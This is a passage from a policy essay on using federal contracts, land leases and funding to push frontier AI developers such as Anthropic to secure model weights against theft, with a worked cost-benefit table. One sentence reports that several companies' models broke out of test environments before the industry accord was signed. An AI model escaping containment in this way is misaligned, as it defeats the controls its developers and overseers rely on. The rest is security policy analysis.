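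The government's interest in security also varies. Congress ordered a security framework for AI, but the Defense Department has suspended outside assessments under CMMC, and its leaders put speed first. A developer could reasonably doubt that a strict security clause would last long enough to justify a new building.

Some evidence suggests that federal terms also protect other customers. Schoemaker argues that companies often extend the practices they develop for government work to their commercial business, and that federal purchasing helped make NIST's cybersecurity framework a de facto standard worldwide. Crowell & Moring expects the AI security rules in the 2026 defence act to influence the wider market in the same way. But the adoption of a framework doesn't show that thefts fell. A developer can also build a separate government service and leave its commercial clusters unchanged, so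 other customers benefit reliably only if the contract covers every copy of the weights.

### A worked example

A developer has a financial reason to comply when:

profit on federal sales + its own avoided losses + profit on added private sales > cost of complying

Federal sales count only if the developer would lose them by refusing. The avoided losses equal the reduction in the yearly chance of theft multiplied by what a theft would cost the company. The costs should include research delays as well as money, although the example leaves delays out at first.

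Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, because it recently published a prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, gives revenue of $35 billion for the 12 months to September 2026.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35 billion a year | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Federal sales | $350 million a year | The most that "less than 1%" of revenue allows |
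| Profit on each additional sale | 50% | Assumed |
| Developer's loss from one theft | $5 billion | Assumed |
| Reduction in the yearly chance of theft | 1, 2 or 4 percentage points, depending on the measures | Assumed |
| Added private sales | 0%, 0.2% or 0.5% of revenue, depending on the measures | Assumed |

Estimates of what protection costs are scarce. Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 sites seems to include computing equipment that a developer would buy anyway, and nobody appears to have published a figure for SL4. The example therefore compares three packages of measures:

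- **Basic:** an inventory of copies, two-person approval and incident reports, at an assumed $20 million a year.
- **Middle:** the basic measures plus outbound limits, theft drills and confidential computing for inference, at about $250 million a year. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or at least $14.6 billion a year at that rate. If half of that served customers and confidential computing slowed it by 3%, the lost capacity would cost about $220 million. The basic measures and an assumed $10 million for meters and tests make up the rest.
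- **Strict:** the middle measures plus a shielded and isolated site, at about $1.25 billion a year. This takes a $20 billion site, assumes that security accounts for a quarter of its cost, and spreads that $5 billion over five years.

| Millions of dollars a year | Basic | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on federal sales | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Developer's own avoided losses | 50 | 100 | 200 |
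| Profit on added private sales | 0 | 35 | 88 |
| Total benefit | 225 | 310 | 463 |
| Cost | 20 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Gain or loss from complying | +205 | +60 | −787 |

The contract changes the developer's decision only for the middle package. The basic measures would pay for themselves without any federal sales, because they cost $20 million and avoid $50 million of losses. The strict measures would lose money even with the federal sales.

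The result for the middle package is also fragile. The developer needs at least $230 million a year in federal sales to break even, so one of the 2025 agreements wouldn't be enough, even if the department spent the full $200 million every year. thezvi reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. At that margin, the benefits of the middle package would fall to about $146 million and the developer would refuse. The margin on an additional sale is probably higher, because salaries and research don't grow with every new customer, but 50% is only a guess.

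Whether the strict package is worthwhile for the developer depends more on its own losses from a theft than on federal sales. The developer would break even if it expected a theft to cost about $25 billion, slightly over 1% of the $2 trillion valuation. With the original $5 billion loss, federal sales would have to reach about $1.9 billion a year for it to break even, more than five times the assumed amount. An agency that wants strict security could therefore achieve more by convincing executives and investors that theft is likely and expensive than by offering a slightly larger contract.

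### Benefits that money can't buy

Some security measures are available only through the government, including encryptors stronger than the SL5 draft requires and the Trusted Foundry programme, in which the government checks the factories that make sensitive chips. The programme would probably help more with encryptors and security chips than with leading accelerators, which need the most advanced factories.

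Access to government vetting could matter most, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts as one way to obtain it. A company generally can't apply for clearances itself; an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that involves classified information. Federal investigators then examine the people who need access. An engineer who maintains a commercial training cluster may never need classified access, so the agency might have to include that engineer's work in a classified contract or find a separate legal basis for the vetting.

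Nevo also proposes government help that developers couldn't buy. The government could share previously secret methods for protecting chips from tampering. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA could test developers' systems by attacking them every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insider credentials. The government could also share threat intelligence, and Nevo recommends faster clearances so that more company staff could read it.

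A developer that only wants protection against criminals has little use for most of this help. A developer worried about attacks by a state might accept strict terms to get it, since no other supplier can offer the same help. But the June 2026 memorandum on AI security already promised partnerships to any "willing" company, possibly including vetting and joint attack exercises. If agencies give this help to developers that haven't accepted weight-security terms, those developers have one less reason to sign. Agencies could offer general advice to everyone and reserve the scarcest help, such as vetting and secret equipment, for companies that agree to independent tests.

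### The pressures developers already face

A federal contract adds to commitments developers have already made. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks describe how the companies intend to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of these measures are voluntary.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so the limits of what is feasible don't alone explain the low scores. The researchers scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also work for SaferAI and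 took their criteria from an earlier paper led by Campos, one of the team, so they were partly judging companies against their own organisation's ideas.

For contracts, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found matters more than the scores. Companies often promise to take important steps "as appropriate" or say they "may consider" them. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. On weight security, Nevo found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies can revise these plans at any time, but they need the agency's agreement to change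 a contract.

The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that make the frameworks matter more. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code asks signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including criminals and insiders. It exempts models less capable than one anybody can download. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, more than seven times the ceiling of a 2025 defence agreement.

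California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of a year's sales. The law requires companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so regulators might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign state.

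On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. They signed after several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments.

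At a meeting on 3 December, administration officials and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

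The White House AI accord is unlikely to improve weight security much. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments at length, and they concern the behaviour of models, not the theft of weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. Measures that stop a model from reaching outside systems can still make it harder for a thief to send data out. An agency could ask the auditors who check the commitments to run exfiltration tests too, which would cost less than a separate inspection if they have the right expertise.

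### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic has shown that a leading developer will give up federal sales over terms it rejects. Its contract with the Defense Department barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the designation threatened a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic said publicly that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

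The government relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the department exclude risky suppliers from certain purchases. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had used this law to retaliate against Anthropic for criticising government policy. She also found that the company had received no notice or chance to respond. The ruling didn't require the department to keep buying Claude, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* points out.

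On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, although the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the whole government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear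 the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by late November.

Anthropic kept growing throughout. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, and that its share sale raised about $81.3 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows from Anthropic's models to replacements. Each side can apparently manage without the other, which limits how much pressure a contract can exert.

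The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and Anthropic treated its limits as a matter of principle. A developer might accept weight security requirements more readily, since most companies say they want weight security and it protects their property. The case is therefore good evidence that a large developer can afford to refuse the government's terms, but it only weakly suggests that one would refuse security terms.

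Anthropic's designation also shows that the government may have more power through its influence over other customers than through its own purchases. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, far more than its direct federal sales. It argued that the designation under the first law covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, not everything a contractor does with it. If such uses made up 2% of Anthropic's revenue, an assumed figure, they would still bring in $350 million a year in profit, twice the profit on direct federal sales in the worked example. A rule that contractors may use only models with tested weight security for sensitive defence work would put that profit at stake as well.

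Such a rule would have to avoid the faults Judge Lin found. A requirement that applied to every developer equally, with published tests and a chance to correct failures, would look much less like retaliation. Officials would also have to treat security features consistently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence its model through training and updates. Developers need similar control to respond to a break-in, and they will hesitate to build it if agencies treat it as a threat in itself.

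### Other federal levers

A developer short of electricity and space might value federal land more than a contract. In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies leases on Defense and Energy Department land for large AI data centres. Companies that took a lease would have had to follow standards for digital, physical and supply chain security. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

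Under that approach, unlike a purchase, the security terms would have applied to the training site itself, and a developer would have agreed to them before construction, when shielding is cheapest. The land might also have been worth a lot to the developer. Suppose a site with ready power let a developer open a cluster six months sooner, and the cluster brought in $4 billion a year in revenue. At the 50% margin assumed earlier, those six months would be worth $1 billion, almost as much as a year of the strict package. But a lease covers only one site, so it wouldn't protect copies at the developer's other sites.

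Direct funding would work even if federal sales stayed small. Nevo suggests that the Defense or Energy Department start with small pilot sites that run finished models, using them to test equipment and train staff. The department would then build full-scale SL5 sites with companies. The government would own these sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, as with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The pilot sites could also securely hold a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training.

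In the worked example, such spending would be justified if a theft did $50 billion of harm to people outside the company. Cutting the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points would then be worth $2 billion a year to them. The developer's shortfall on the strict package is about $787 million a year, so the public would gain even if taxpayers paid all of it. The $50 billion is an assumption, and the case would fail if the harm were below about $20 billion. Taxpayers might also pay for work the developer would have done anyway, and government ownership gives agencies more control over a developer's research than many companies would accept.

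Export controls show that the government can put much more pressure on developers by regulating them than by buying from them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint, and brought them back after the department lifted the restrictions. The restrictions interrupted service for paying customers everywhere, whereas a refusal to sell to agencies had put less than 1% of the company's revenue at risk. But export controls are a poor tool for setting security standards because they take models away from customers who have done nothing wrong, and a sudden order gives a developer no time to build security measures.

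### Delay, smaller firms and paper compliance

Many developers will object most strongly to the delay. The worked example leaves out the cost of delay, which could exceed all the others. If all of Anthropic's growth had come two weeks later, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $930 million lower, more than two and a half times the most it could have earned from federal agencies in a year. This is an extreme case, because security work wouldn't delay every source of growth. Still, it explains why a company might accept an expensive building but reject a rule that slowed its researchers.

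Nevo replies that the government can pay to develop protections now without requiring anyone to use them immediately. This keeps research moving but leaves models exposed until someone turns the protections on. Another reply is that common terms would slow every American developer, so none would fall behind the others. That works only if most of them sell to the government, and it doesn't help against foreign rivals. The best answer is to favor measures that delay research less. Inventories, independent meters and protected inference affect researchers much less than a ban on interactive work with the weights.

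Smaller firms complain instead that the requirements would take a larger share of their revenue. The basic package would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue about 0.06% of its sales, but the same $20 million would be 10% of sales for a start-up with $200 million in revenue. A firm with fewer sites would spend somewhat less, but it would still need many of the same specialists and tests. Large firms could then win federal work because they can afford to comply, even when a smaller rival has a better product.

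Letting small firms use sites that have already passed assessment would reduce the advantage larger firms have, and government-funded pilot sites could offer the same service. Neither would help a small firm that trains a leading model on its own cluster. Theft of that model would be as dangerous as theft of a larger rival's, so a lower standard for the small firm would encourage thieves to target it first. Subsidising its security would be fairer than lowering the standard.

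The third objection is that developers will produce paperwork instead of improving security. Companies have done so before. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes steady settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted the government's cybersecurity terms without investing enough to meet them. The firm expects the new AI rules to become a prime target for the same kind of enforcement. However, these lawsuits come years after the violations.

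Tests with measurable results are a better safeguard, but only if officials understand the results. Schoemaker recommends mandatory training on AI risk for federal purchasing staff and a central group of experts to support assessments, with the government making the final decision. The cost would be modest because only a few developers would need the strictest checks. Without this expertise, an agency could receive an accurate report that a cluster had failed its exfiltration test and still renew the contract.
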